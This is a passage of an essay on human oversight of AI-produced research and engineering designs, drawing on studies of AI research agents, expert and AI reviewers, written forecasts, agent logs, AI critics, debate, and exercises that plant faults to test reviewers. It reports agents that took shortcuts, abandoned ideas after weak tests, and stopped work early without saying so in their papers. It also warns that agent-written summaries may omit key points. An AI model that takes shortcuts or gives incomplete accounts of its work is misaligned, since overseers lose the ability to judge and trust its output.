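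Combining results is also a problem. Ten papers may each report evidence that a system is safe, but if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption about how such systems behave, together they may provide little more evidence than one. The overseer faces the same problem with ten reviewers who share a gap in their knowledge. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science often recovers from shared mistakes. For example, experiments helped change physicists' widespread belief in an ether that carried light. But if people release a dangerous system because of a mistaken safety assessment, they may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

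Bowkis and colleagues' argument is about future systems. They have not measured whether AI mistakes are harder to spot than human ones, and they say many current AI mistakes are fairly easy to catch. But they make a good case that a measurable result can still rest on a judgement nobody has checked.

### Agents' papers judged by people who had done the same research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used overseers with about as much relevant practice as anyone could have. They took the central question from each of two unpublished AI papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

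One paper scored 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But the agents dropped those ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data and wrote papers about what had not worked. One author said it was "a huge leap" to draw a general conclusion from a few failed attempts.

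The experts may not have needed their special experience to see these flaws. AI reviewers that read only the finished papers raised many of the same objections, but they listed the worst flaws alongside many trivial ones and mostly recommended a "weak reject" where the experts had no doubt about rejecting. The agents added caveats and carried on. The Glasgow physicists had a similar difficulty with the Russian book on sapphire, which mentioned the fat on the thread without conveying how much it mattered. The experts' main contribution to judging the papers seems to have been knowing which flaws were fatal.

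Both papers were bad, so the study cannot show whether the authors or the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. A reviewer who rejected everything would have got both right. The authors also knew an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some organisers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they acknowledge this could have affected the study. GPT-5.6 Sol made most of the same mistakes when given one of the two tasks.

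Ordinary conference reviewers would have been a less reliable test. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, judged the same papers. The two committees disagreed about roughly one paper in four, and a second run of the process would have turned away about half of the papers that got in. Adding reviewers can average out this random disagreement, but not a gap in knowledge that all of them share.

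### What an overseer can do about it

The most direct remedy is to add a reviewer who has built similar things, which in the invented example raised the share of working designs from 31% to 53%. The crystallographers who found the A-Lab's mistakes had this kind of experience. But if a design is unusual, there may be no one who has built anything like it. Kirgis and colleagues could find ideal judges only because those judges had already answered the questions, which left little reason to give the work to an AI system.

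Overseers can also write down forecasts and score them later. Before their experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators what the agents would achieve. The median forecast gave a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept". Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. But nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, and the agents overcame all but one technical obstacle. Without written forecasts, the collaborators might not have noticed that they had underestimated the agents' engineering.

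Scoring an overseer's forecasts takes many results, however. In the invented example, an overseer who believed that 43% of her approved designs would work, when only 27% would, would have to build about 40 of them before chance became an unlikely explanation for the difference. She would also have to build some of the designs she rejected to learn whether any were good. A good record on ordinary designs might not carry over to strange ones, so she should record how confident she is in each forecast. The experts in SciPredict, the study of published experiments, were often wrong but could tell which results were predictable.

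Collins's proposal that scientists report how hard a result was to get would be easy to apply to AI agents, since software can log everything they do. One agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but stopped after five hours, when the first method gave some positive results. This is in the log, but an overseer who read only the finished paper would probably not have guessed it. Such records also reveal failures that a developer might prefer not to mention. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports every run of an automated research system, 13 during development and five afterwards.

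A log of an agent's attempts can be too long for anyone to read, and a summary written by the agent may omit the important part. The number of attempts is also harder to interpret than it would be if a person had done the work. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, so a large number may not mean the work was difficult.

If the overseer suspects a particular part, she can have just that part built and tested. Making the joint between the two alloys and heating it in water costs far less than making the whole valve. This only works if she suspects the right part, so it would not have helped the reviewer who had no doubts about the grease. It also misses faults that appear only when the parts work together. A trial that is too small can also lead people to reject a sound design, as happened when the agents gave up their most ambitious ideas because of a few weak experiments.

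AI critics can review far more work than people can, and they may draw on knowledge the overseer lacks. In Fujimura's system, a critic from a different family of models reruns the study from its records instead of only reading the paper. This can catch a result that does not follow from the data, but is less likely to catch a badly chosen question or data that could never have answered it. AI reviewers also supplied the evidence that the system's papers were good, rating them at or near the standard of a workshop, which is smaller and less selective than a main conference. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviewers were more generous than the experts.

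A critic trained on much the same text as the designer may share its gaps in knowledge, even if a different company made it. Some researchers hope to get more from critics through debate, in which two AI systems argue about a piece of work until a person has to judge only one disputed point. Bowkis and colleagues reply that this point may still be hard to judge, such as how relevant a certain experiment is. They think breaking up the work is useful as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole, and that nobody yet knows how often this is true of alignment research.

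### Whether overseers would lose their skill

If AI systems do most of the building, fewer people will learn by building, and those who already have the skill may lose it. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that people are already not very good at catching errors in AI models' work, and could easily become complacent because handing research over might seem to go well at first. It is plausible that people who review AI designs will get worse at it over time, but nobody seems to have measured this.

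During the pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, designers grew more confident while they had no tests to correct them. The parallel with overseeing AI designs is only partial, because those designers went on designing and lost only the results. An overseer would design nothing herself, but she might see the results of far more designs than any engineer could produce in a career. Chick-sexers become very accurate without making anything, so she might keep her judgement, or even improve it, if she regularly found out which designs had failed.

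Overseers might not learn why a result happened just by seeing it. An overseer who hears that a glass tube has cracked does not learn that the glassblower slows her hand as the wall thins. What overseers have learned from their own practice may also go out of date if AI systems change how things are built. Collins, for example, marked correct answers wrong because he remembered an older reason for putting detectors underground.

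One way to detect a loss of skill would be to slip faulty designs in among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch each year. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise for research, in which one team has an AI system hide errors in papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. A falling score would be a clear warning, but a steady one would be less reassuring because the people planting the faults can use only faults they know about.

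An organisation could also train future reviewers by keeping some people building by hand. This would be expensive, and the benefit would be hard to see. A company whose AI system can design a pump in minutes has little commercial reason to pay an apprentice to fit seals for a year, even if she would later be the only person there to question the choice of grease in a design.
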